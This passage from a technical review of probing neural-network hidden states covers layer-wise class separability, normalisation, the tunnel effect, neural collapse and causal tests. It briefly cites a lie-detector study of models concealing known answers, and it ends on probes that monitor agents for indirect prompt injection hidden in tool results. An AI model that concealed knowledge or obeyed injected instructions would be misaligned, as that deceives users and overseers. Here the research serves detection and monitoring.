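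*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that a frozen probe's failure doesn't establish that the hidden states contain no recoverable information. Its frozen probes lost more than 40% of their accuracy when the researchers removed only the numbering from the input sentences.

### Before or after the final normalisation?

Retraining the probe removes the mismatch, but the last point of a layer profile may still measure a different kind of vector, because the Hugging Face library normalises only the last of the states it returns for Qwen2 and Llama. *Refit the Probe* reports the same behaviour for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, and *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports it for GPT-2 and T5.

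How much this matters depends on the measure. Llama and Qwen models divide each hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing and adds a learned offset at the end. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that a linear probe can absorb every step except the division, because the divisor differs from token to token and no fixed matrix can reproduce the division.

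If all the hidden states had the same length, even the division would be harmless, because it would multiply them all by the same constant. Real lengths come close to this at the end of the model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that, in seven models, the length of the last prompt token's hidden state varied least after the last block. Aparin and Gaintseva also trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on ordinary hidden states, on the same states rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Probes trained on the rescaled states did about as well as those trained on the originals, while probes trained on the lengths performed near chance.

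Normalisation should therefore do little to a retrained probe for these labels at the last token. Results from GPT-2 are consistent with this, though they concern grammar rather than class labels. Probes correctly recovered 77.6% of the grammatical links between words from raw states and 77.4% from normalised ones, each at its best depth. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the greatest depths, where the raw states grow sharply in length. A difference of that size is small, but it is about as large as many of the late declines in class accuracy.

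Normalisation affects distances and plots much more. If it shrinks the typical coordinate from 20 to 1, the distance between the class means also shrinks about twentyfold, although the classes overlap no more than before. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* that the distance between idiomatic and literal sentences drops sharply at the last layer of Gemma-3-1B, and this shrinkage could explain the drop. In a series of plots, normalisation can change the scale of the last panel, and its learned weights can also change the panel's leading axes.

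When hidden states are averaged over tokens, the result also depends on whether they are rescaled before or after averaging. If a text has two tokens with hidden states (100, 0) and (0, 1), averaging first and then rescaling to length 1 gives roughly (1, 0.01), so the second token contributes almost nothing. Rescaling each token first gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). If a profile switches from one order to the other at the last layer, that layer weights the tokens differently from the earlier ones.

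### Large coordinates and the probe's penalty

Some hidden states have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that very few principal components accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and that this concentration ended in the last layers. A PCA plot or a distance measure can change abruptly there because the largest components have shrunk. Very large coordinates can also make two directions look more alike than they are. In Gemma-3-4B and 12B, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) had to set such coordinates to zero before comparing the directions for negation in different languages.

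The usual remedy is to standardise every coordinate separately at each layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) did this because the variances of the coordinates differed substantially between layers, which can make some probes harder to train than others. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) did it to stop a few coordinates with very large values from dominating a classifier based on class averages.

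However, standardising doesn't make a classifier based on the difference between averages cancel noise. The lie-detector study used this method to identify answers that a model knew but concealed. Accuracy rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43 and fell back towards its baseline in the late layers, a far steeper decline than most retrained probes show. The same decline would appear if the information remained but the late layers added variation that a trained probe could subtract.

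Scale also changes the effect of regularisation, the penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise. If a layer's hidden states are 8 times smaller, the probe needs weights 8 times larger to give the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 64 times as large. A factor of 8 is realistic, since Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* that the typical size of a coordinate grew about eightfold between the early and late layers of OLMo-2 1B. Late-layer probes seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much random noise as early ones, but only about twice as much once the noise was scaled to each layer. A final normalisation can reverse that growth in a single step, so a penalty that suits the second-to-last layer may be far too strong at the last.

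Penalising a probe's weights too strongly or too weakly lowers its accuracy. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), probes had to distinguish counts whose hidden states were crowded together, and the best probe was right 67.1% of the time. Stronger penalties kept the weights too small to separate neighbouring counts, while removing the penalty increased the weights by nearly half and lowered accuracy to 63.3%. Weak penalties are risky because, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows, an unregularised probe amplifies directions along which the hidden states barely vary but which happen to correlate with the label.

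A good check is to refit the probes at every layer with a wide range of penalties. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this for TabPFNv2, a transformer for tables, because probe accuracy jumped between layers 8 and 9. The jump stayed between 29 and 32 percentage points across penalties that differed by a factor of 10,000, so the choice of penalty couldn't have produced it. The check is more important for a late dip of one point, which the choice of penalty could more easily produce.

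### Too few examples can create a decline

A retrained probe is also only as good as its training sample. Suppose a simple probe uses the difference between the two class averages in *n* training examples. The true means are 4 apart, and the hidden states vary with a standard deviation of 1 in *d* directions. The error in the estimated averages grows with *d* and shrinks with *n*, which gives:

accuracy ≈ Φ(8 ÷ √(16 + 4*d*/*n*))

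Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. The best possible accuracy is 97.7% whatever the value of *d*, but the measured accuracy isn't:

| Training examples | Variation in 100 directions | Variation in 4,096 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 97% |

If the late layers spread the hidden states over more directions, as Chakraborty and colleagues found on ordinary instructions, separability measured on a hundred examples could fall steeply even though the classes are just as separable as before. The remedy is to repeat the measurement with more examples. If the dip shrinks, the small sample caused at least part of it.

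Perfect separation of the training data does not rule this out, because it is common in small samples. *RAPTOR* (2026) found it in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

A two-axis PCA plot can hide a class difference that a linear probe detects, however many examples are plotted. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), items from two fine-tuning datasets overlapped completely on the first two principal components, although a linear probe could separate them. If the last layers move a class difference into low-variance directions, the classes will blur together in the plot but remain separable by a probe.

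### Testing the compression hypothesis in diffusion models

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested several of these explanations in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They studied diffusion language models, which start from a partly masked text and revise many positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The label was whether a program would pass its tests. They averaged the hidden states over the program's tokens and computed the AUC separately for each problem.

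In LLaDA-flash, a model with about 102 billion parameters, the AUC fell towards the output. Miglani and colleagues suspected that the late layers were converting the hidden states into output-token directions and squeezing out the signal for correctness. But their first measurements had mixed raw and normalised last states, so they measured the two separately:

| Model | Best layer | Last block, raw | Last block, normalised |
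|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| LLaDA-flash | 0.800 | 0.684 | 0.698 |
| Stable-DiffCoder-8B | 0.730 | 0.609 | 0.633 |

The decline in LLaDA-flash and Stable-DiffCoder was present before normalisation, which recovered 12% and 20% of it, respectively. DiffuCoder's raw states showed almost no decline, and normalisation lowered its AUC slightly. Normalisation may have affected the models differently because Miglani and colleagues applied it to DiffuCoder's states after averaging over tokens and to the other two models' states before averaging.

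They then tested the compression hypothesis in DiffuCoder. They took the 64 strongest singular directions of its output matrix (the equivalent of the unembedding) and divided each hidden state into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it:

| Part of the hidden state | Best layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the output-token subspace | 0.781 | 0.741 |
| Outside it | 0.829 | 0.811 |

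The inside score fell by more than the outside score, whereas it should have risen relative to the outside score if the late layers had moved the signal into output-token directions. A small neural network did no better than the best linear probe, so there was no sign that the signal had taken a nonlinear form. Miglani and colleagues conclude that the tests don't support the hypothesis.

That is fair for DiffuCoder, but its AUC drops by only 0.004, so there is almost no decline to explain. Testing the split and the neural network on LLaDA-flash and Stable-DiffCoder, where the AUC drops by about 0.12, would be more informative. The study's standard probe is the difference between class averages, so the drop in those two models could still come from variation that a trained probe would subtract. Every drop is also slightly exaggerated because it is measured from the best layer, which is the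 highest point on a noisy curve. DiffuCoder's scores apparently come from only 95 attempts at 19 problems.

### What carries over to next-token models

Normalisation explained little of the drop in the diffusion model, which is encouraging for studies of ordinary language models but doesn't replace running the same comparison on them. A diffusion model uses the hidden state at a position to predict the token at that position, whereas a next-token model uses it to predict the following token, so training may affect their last layers differently.

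Correctness is also an unusual label because it shows up in the output. On the DiffuCoder attempts, the model's certainty about its tokens predicted success without a probe, with an AUC of 0.838, the same as the probe on the last block. The last layer has to preserve whatever determines that certainty, so under the next-token explanation we should expect hardly any decline here. The lack of a decline therefore isn't evidence that joy or anger would stay separable too. Miglani and colleagues also probed Qwen2.5-Coder, a next-token model, and found that the probe performed best near the final layers. This fits the same reasoning, although the model had different tasks and training.

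The methods apply to other models more easily than the results do. In any open model, researchers can compare raw and normalised last states and split the hidden state by its output-token directions. For a next-token model, the best test would use a label that barely affects the next token and start with a model in which retrained probe performance clearly declines.

### Can a nonlinear probe find what a linear one misses?

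If a late layer rearranged joy and anger into the diagonal pattern from the first section, a small neural network trained as a probe could still separate them, so it is useful to compare its accuracy with a linear probe's at that layer. If only the linear probe's accuracy falls, the layer has changed how the label is encoded. If both fall, the label has become harder to recover in general, or the neural network probe needs more training data.

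The evidence so far mostly suggests that nonlinear probes recover little that linear probes miss. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared linear probes with neural-network probes at 19 layers of four audio-language models, including the last decoder layers, for labels such as tone of voice. The neural networks gave no meaningful improvement at any layer tested. Zhang and Zhong's emotion probes were also nonlinear, and they still lost about a point by the last layer.

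*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested vectors that make a model perform a task, in 72 combinations of model and task. In five, a neural network recovered information that both the logit lens and the tuned lens missed. Two of the five involved instruction-tuned models asked for a word's first letter, and the network worked best at layer 38 of 42 in Gemma and layer 32 of 32 in Llama. But both lenses rely on the unembedding, so a linear probe trained on the labels might have worked as well as the network. The study also discarded six apparent successes because the network did well on arbitrary labels too.

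Information can also be missing at one token position but present at another. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) examined the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A linear probe on the final hidden state at the end-of-text marker was only 24% accurate at identifying which of 16 spatial relations a caption contained, while a probe using only the caption's word counts was 63% accurate. Yet the relation could be identified almost perfectly from the final hidden states at the positions of the relation words themselves ("on", "beneath").

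### Telling the cases apart

For a decline at the output, these tests would separate the possible causes:

1. Save the hidden states directly after the last block, both before and after the final normalisation, and fit a probe to each. If only the normalised states show a decline, the last block didn't cause it.
2. Apply the best layer's probe without change, then retrain it at the last layer. If only the frozen probe declines, the cause is rotation or variation that a new probe can subtract.
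3. To distinguish those two, measure the gap and the spread along the old probe's direction, relative to the typical length of the hidden states. Rotation reduces the gap, while added variation increases the spread.
4. If the retrained probe declines too, refit it with a range of penalties and with more examples. A decline that survives both probably reflects a smaller gap or variation that no linear probe can subtract.
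5. Train a small neural network on the same states, with a control task, and repeat the probe at other token positions.

The best-supported decline is the 3.8-point drop for sentiment reported by Odonnat and colleagues. They retrained their probes at every depth and used the last states before the final normalisation, so neither rotation nor that normalisation can explain the drop. It could still come from a smaller gap between classes, more variation within them, class information taking a nonlinear form, or the averaging over tokens.

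## When does separation keep rising to the last layer?

If the next-token explanation of the late decline is right, a network trained on the class labels should keep separating those classes all the way to the output, and a late decline should affect only labels that training didn't reward. Most language models share one training objective, so many of the useful comparisons come from image models.

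### Classifiers trained on the labels themselves

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, trained networks to classify small images, mostly of clothing, and measured how well each layer separated the classes. They call their measure the separation fuzziness:

*D* = tr(*S*_W *S*_B⁺)

*S*_W and *S*_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices from the earlier formulas. The ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts *S*_B only along the directions in which the class means differ. A low *D* means well-separated classes. For two equally large classes with means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1, *D* is ¼, and adding a hundred irrelevant axes leaves it at ¼. But *D* doesn't cancel noise the way a probe can, so it is 9 in the earlier example where subtracting one coordinate from another separates the classes perfectly.

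In well-trained networks, *D* fell by roughly the same factor at every layer:

*D* after layer *l* ≈ ρˡ × *D* of the raw images

In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so *D* halved about every three and a half layers, and about 2% of it remained by the last hidden layer. *D* is a ratio of variances, so each layer shrank the spread within the classes by about 10% relative to the distances between their means. This is the same steady rise in separation that Alain and Bengio saw in image networks, here measured as a rate.

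The pattern comes from training, because in an untrained network *D* could even increase with depth. It was less clear in an 18-layer residual network and absent without batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate using its values across a batch of examples. Transformers usually normalise each hidden state separately, so they may not follow the same law. He and Su computed *D* on the training images, and separation on new images could be less regular.

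Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, offer a reason for the constant rate. They study networks in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and prove that when gradient descent starts from small, orthogonal weights, learning happens only within a small subspace of each matrix. In all other directions, every hidden layer multiplies its input by the same small factor, so variation irrelevant to the labels shrinks at the same rate in each layer. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs and no nonlinear functions, so for real networks this is at best a plausible mechanism.

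If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last layer can approach an extreme called neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties:

1. The hidden states of each class shrink to their class mean.
2. The class means lie equally far from the overall mean, with equal and maximal angles between them.
3. The output layer's weight row for each class points towards that class's mean.
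4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the overall mean, is −1/(*C* − 1), which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes. This arrangement requires that the number of classes be at most one more than the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The classes must also be balanced, and similar inputs mustn't have different labels. Researchers dispute how closely real networks approach this state. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspections of trained networks don't support a full collapse of each class to a single point.

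### The tunnel effect

The same training that separates the trained classes can make other classes harder to separate. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023) trained image classifiers and fitted linear probes at each layer. In a 19-layer network trained on ten object classes, probe accuracy on those classes reached 95% of its final value by layer 7. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but tightened the clusters and moved the class means further apart. The number of directions with appreciable variance fell to about the number of classes.

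They then trained probes on ten classes the networks had not been trained on. In most experiments, these probes worked best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse from there to the output. We'd expect this from compression, because if every hidden state lies near one of ten points, a probe for new classes can learn little more than which original class each image resembles.

Sentiment in a language model is a similar case, since training never used it as a label. But the unfamiliar classes also came with unfamiliar images, whereas sentiment is a new label for ordinary text.

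Strong tunnels also turn out to depend on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 image networks under different conditions and probed them on eight unfamiliar datasets each. For each dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer:

| Accuracy retained, on average | Harun and colleagues' term | Networks |
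|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Negligible tunnel | 4 |
| 90% to 95% | Weak | 8 |
| 80% to 90% | Medium | 13 |
| Below 80% | Strong | 39 |

These counts depend on the conditions tested, so they don't measure how common tunnels are in practice. Among widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel.

Training on more classes increased the retained accuracy the most. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised it from 64% to 78%. Higher resolution also helped. In one 17-layer network, the tunnel began at layer 9 with 32 × 32 pixel images and at layer 13 with 224 × 224 pixel images. Network size relative to the data mattered much less here, although Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed tunnels mainly to networks being too large for their task.

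A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one per token. If the number of classes matters as much for text as for images, language models should have weak tunnels or none. The measured declines fit this prediction. In Odonnat and colleagues' nine models, sentiment accuracy at the last layer was 93% of its value at a relative depth of 0.6, which would count as a weak tunnel. However, the prediction extends a trend found with at most 100 classes to a vocabulary hundreds of times larger.

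### When the classes are next tokens

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which serves as its class label, so the next token's separability should rise to the last layer. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested this in a wide range of models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression from the hidden state to the next token's number in the vocabulary. The share of variance that the regression couldn't explain fell by a nearly constant factor per layer, up to the last. Over the same layers, the current token became harder to recover.

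The direction of these results supports the explanation, but the measure is strange. Token numbers are mostly arbitrary, so token 500 isn't halfway in meaning between tokens 400 and 600. In many vocabularies, common tokens tend to have lower numbers, so the regression may largely measure how common the next token is. The improvement can also be tiny. In GPT-1, the unexplained share fell by 0.7% per layer, or about 7% across its 12 layers.

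Better evidence comes from methods that predict the token itself, such as the tuned lens, whose predictions tended to improve with each layer. Some information about the token is available very early. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear map for each layer of two 32-billion-parameter models to recover the final token. At layer 1, the map ranked that token first about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000.

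He and Su also tested models with other training objectives. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words. In these models, the law didn't hold for next tokens but did appear for hidden words, though with more noise, as the explanation predicts. In T5, which learns to reconstruct missing spans of text, the law held for neither task. The training objective alone doesn't predict this failure, which may be due to T5's separate encoder and decoder.

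Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in language models. They trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. The usual conditions for collapse all fail here. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and language models rarely train long enough.

The same text can also continue in different ways. More than half of the training sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. After "time", the model produces the same hidden state whatever comes next, so that state can't lie at the mean of every class it belongs to.

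Still, with larger models and longer training, last-layer hidden states with the same next token lay closer together relative to the distances between class means, and the means spread more evenly in all directions. But the match between each class mean and its row of the unembedding didn't improve with scale. We would expect this trend if the last layer groups texts by their next token, but measurements from the last layer alone can't show how the grouping develops with depth.

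### Groups of meaning that form and fade

Under full collapse, similarities in meaning would not affect distances in the last layer. A red circle would be as far from a red square as from a blue star. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on three artificial languages to test whether this happens. In the simplest, each input has an ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The model must output one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. Nothing in training indicates that RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE have anything in common.

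Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the model's last hidden states were for different inputs, then compared these similarities with two ideal patterns. In one, similarity depends on how many attributes two inputs share, and in the other it depends only on whether they have the same label. After 30 passes through the data, the largest model closely matched the pattern based on shared attributes. By 10,000 passes, it had moved towards the pattern based on labels alone.

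Both changes were greater in larger models. Results were broadly similar for the other two languages, which have grammar-like rules, except that the narrowest models kept more of the grouping by meaning in the most complex language.

Zhao and colleagues also compared layers, which is a separate question from whether grouping fades during training. They found that grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. This pattern resembles the late decline in separation, and its cause is relatively clear in these models.

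Yet the loss of grouping needn't affect a linear probe. Suppose inputs that share both attributes have identical hidden states, those that share one are √2 apart, and those that share none are 2 apart. The silhouette score for colour is then about 0.43. After full collapse, all inputs with different labels are equally far apart, and the score falls to 0.25. A linear probe can classify colour perfectly in both cases, because a flat boundary can split eight equidistant points into any two groups.

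A probe can still recover colour after collapse because the label RED_CIRCLE includes it. But in the earlier examples, "night" can follow either a happy text or a sad one, so if all hidden states before "night" collapsed to a single point, no probe could recover the mood. Shade is the equivalent of mood in the artificial language, since dark and light red lead to the same label.

If the next-token explanation is right, distance measures can fall for almost any label, but probe accuracy should fall mainly for labels that can't be inferred from the next token. This distinction is less clean in real models because they have more tokens than dimensions, so a flat boundary can't divide the token classes in every possible way.

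It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. The models in the artificial-language experiments trained on small datasets thousands of times over, whereas large models typically train on most of their text about once.

### Examples in the prompt or further training

Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, lets researchers change the objective while keeping the model and the questions the same. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They either put five solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model to answer with the correct letter. At each layer, they clustered the last-token hidden states without using labels, then compared the clusters with the subjects and the correct answers. They measured the agreement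 with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Subject, five examples (early layers) | Answer, five examples (late layers) | Answer, fine-tuned (late layers) | Answer, if clusters matched the fine-tuned model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

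The fine-tuned models have modest scores, but they also chose the right letter only 62% to 78.5% of the time. If their clusters matched their own choices exactly, they would score about what the last column shows, assuming balanced letters and evenly spread errors. Their actual scores are close to those values, so their late layers group the questions almost entirely by the letter the model is about to output.

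This is what the explanation predicts when training rewards the label. But fine-tuning probably didn't make the answers much more linearly separable. The two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models did about as well with five examples as after fine-tuning, so the unembedding must have separated the answers about equally well in both cases. Doimo and colleagues also point out that answers can be linearly separable without forming distinct clusters if many hidden states lie near the boundary. Fine-tuning moved these hidden states away from the boundary.

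The subject clusters were clearest in the first few layers and much less distinct in the second half of the network. This also makes sense, because the subject of a question hardly affects whether the answer is A or B. However, the early clusters may be largely due to the wording of the prompts. If the five examples come from the same subject as the question, as is usual for this benchmark, prompts on one subject share most of their text. Without examples, the score for subjects stayed below 0.27.

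### Images without labels

Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, applied a similar clustering method to three networks trained on ImageNet. In ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier, the images formed one broad cloud at layer 34. Animals separated from objects around layer 97, and the individual classes separated only around layer 140. The classes therefore separate towards the output, as the explanation predicts, but they do so in a few abrupt steps, whereas He and Su found steady separation in shallower networks.

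Doimo's other two networks were transformers. In the Vision Transformer, which was trained to classify the images, class clusters appeared from the middle of the network onward. Image GPT, which was trained without labels to generate images, formed no class clusters, and images of the same class were near neighbours only in its middle layers. This fits the next-token explanation well, since Image GPT predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

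Other self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, show the same tendency. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which middle layers gave the best classification for Image GPT, for AIMv1 (another model that predicts images piece by piece), and for networks trained to colour black-and-white photographs. DINOv2 also learns without labels, but Zhou and colleagues' distance probe peaked near its output, so a lack of labels doesn't always mean an early peak.

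### Embedding models and Capsule Lens

Embedding models are trained to produce a useful final vector. CLIP, for example, learns to place an image's vector close to its own caption's vector and far from the vectors of other captions. This training favors a last layer that separates images by whatever captions tend to mention, so under this explanation, separation should keep rising to the output. In TabPFN-3, the gaps between classes widen in the late layers, which fits this pattern.

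Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, compared CLIP and other visual encoders with language models. For each concept, they took 50 examples and found the smallest range of lengths, and a cone of directions around the average, that contained them all. They call this region a capsule. They then tested it on new examples:

separation score = share of positives inside ÷ (share of positives inside + share of negatives inside)

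A score of 0.5 means the capsule contains equal shares of positive and negative examples. In several visual encoders, the score for objects in photographs rose markedly towards the last layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, the score for text concepts generally fell in the later layers.

The contrast fits the explanation, but the averages across layers differ considerably. The smaller of two CLIP models had an average score of 0.551, which corresponds to a capsule containing about 94% of the positives and 77% of the negatives. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.786 for concepts defined by particular words, which corresponds to 95% of the positives and 26% of the negatives. Towards the end, the visual concepts separate more and the text concepts less, but the visual concepts start from a very low base, far below the text concepts.

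The comparison varies both the training objective and the type of label. The text concepts with the clearest decline were groups of words, and Tang and colleagues read the hidden state at the word itself, so those capsules partly measure the identity of the current token. That identity is known to become harder to recover in deeper layers of language models. The farthest of the 50 examples sets the width of the cone, so a few outliers can lower the score even if a probe would separate the concept just as well.

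Tang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model from scratch. During training, the cones in its last block narrowed from about 67 to 44 degrees on either side of the average direction, while those in blocks 2 to 8 widened. The objective therefore affects the last block differently, but the concepts may not have separated there, because their cones could have narrowed around similar directions.

### What the objective doesn't explain

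Separation can rise through many layers even when training doesn't reward it. Schilling and colleagues studied Deep Belief Networks, an older type of network in which each layer learns to model the output of the layer below. They trained these networks on handwritten digits without labels, and the separation between digits, measured with a distance-based score, still kept rising for tens of layers. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so a network can find these groups just by modelling the images.

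Training without labels is therefore not enough to make class separation decline. Networks in which separation peaks in the middle layers usually have to output something detailed, such as a pixel or a token, but a Deep Belief Network's last layer does not. This suggests that competition from the output task contributes more to the decline than the absence of labels, though no study covered here varied the two separately.

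The objective also can't explain differences between models that share it. On the DBpedia categories, for example, accuracy fell towards the output in Odonnat and colleagues' Llama models but rose in their Qwen and Gemma models. Accuracy was generally better preserved for topics than for sentiment, perhaps because knowing a text's topic helps more in predicting its next word. Researchers could test this by measuring how much knowing each label improves next-token prediction, then checking whether the labels that help least also lose the most accuracy towards the output.

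## Does the best-separated layer show what the model uses, and which layer should a probe read?

A probe works best at the layer where the label is easiest to read, but the model may not use the label there, or at all. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. People who build classifiers or safety monitors on hidden states only need a probe that predicts well, but they still have to choose its layer carefully because the best one varies with the model and the data.

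### Removing what a probe finds

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Each point in a string also has a depth, the number of brackets open there, and any two brackets have a distance, how far apart they are in the tree of nested pairs.

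In the main model, linear probes on the last layer recovered depth moderately well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true values) and distance weakly (0.35). Sharma and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. In a separate test, they blocked the second layer's attention from each closing bracket to its partner:

| Change to the model | Drop in accuracy | Drop after a random change of the same kind |
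|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| Remove 8 distance directions | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| Block attention to the right bracket | 96.7 points | 1.4 points |

The last row comes from four models trained on harder strings. Removing the depth direction made no difference in those models, although depth was easy to decode.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend much more on attention to the right bracket than on the directions the probes found. But their other tests suggest that those directions help attention find the bracket. Attention computes its weights from vectors called queries and keys, and removing the probes' directions from those vectors cut the attention to the right bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. The original test apparently removed the directions from the last layer's output, where the probes read them, which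 is too late to affect attention.

A probe's directions can also miss information that the model uses. The model has to represent the type of the open bracket in order to close it, and a probe recovered the type with 100% accuracy. Yet removing that probe's direction did far less damage than blocking attention, even though the type has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output. If the output doesn't change when a probe's direction is removed, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the label.

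The layer a model relies on can differ between training runs. Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture to match verbs to their subjects in simple sentences. Blocking the second layer's attention from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. In the fourth, the first layer did part of the matching.

### The right count and the wrong answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. But at the last token of the word, linear probes recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words absent from the probes' training data. The probes could also recover the count when the model went on to give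 the wrong answer.

In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and stayed below 80% in every layer. Some of the information apparently never reaches that token. A layer profile measured at the word would not show this.

Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers also suppress the right answer. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute:

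gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the right answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the last attention block widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and the last MLP by another 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5 points.

The gap can widen without suppression. If the right answer rises from 1% to 10% while the wrong one rises from 1% to 30%, the gap grows by 20 points even though the right answer has become more likely. Datta and colleagues also measured the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, where it has to be positive by the end. Their patching experiment gives more direct evidence. Copying the output of one late attention head from a run with the right answer into another run moved the model away from that answer. A stronger test would be to switch off the late components and check whether the model counts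 better.

It is also unclear whether the models had computed the count. Researchers trained each probe on prompts about its own letter, so the probe may have detected the word's spelling and done the counting itself. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the same probe on prompts about a different letter.

### Pushing along the probe direction

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the hidden states, which is called steering. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. They then added multiples of the probe's direction to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B as it solved school maths problems. At layer 24, adding a negative multiple shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and adding a positive multiple lengthened it to 283.

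At other layers, the direction didn't work as a control for length. A positive push shortened answers at layer 8, but the same push at layer 16 made 67% of them run to the 1,024-token limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing these results and didn't test random directions for comparison.

They point out that steering shows the direction can control length, but not that the model normally uses it to do so. To see why, suppose the model uses a direction *u*, and the probe's direction *w* has a cosine of 0.3 with it. (This is about the angle between a probe's weights and the difference between class means in one of the earlier LLaMA studies.) If a hidden state is 4*u*, then:

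- Adding 10*w* moves it by 10 × 0.3 = 3 along *u*, which could easily change the output.
- Removing its component along *w* lowers its value along *u* from 4 to 3.64, which might change nothing.

Steering would suggest that the model uses *w* and removal that it doesn't, even though both tests use the same model and probe. A large push may also produce hidden states that never occur in normal use.

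Copying a hidden state from one ordinary run into another avoids unnatural values, but the result still depends on where in the network the state is copied. In the bracket models, copying the state at the closing bracket restored none of the right answers when done just before the second attention block and all of them when done just after. The complete recovery was guaranteed, because no later block brings in information from other positions, but the failure of the earlier copy shows that the decisive information arrived through that attention block. An intervention can also come too late, as changes to the input month did in the last third of the layers in the calendar experiments.

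### A monitor doesn't need a causal direction

A probe can be useful even if the model fails to act on what the probe detects. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied models that use tools such as email. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message that the model reads. The researchers used probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained such instructions.

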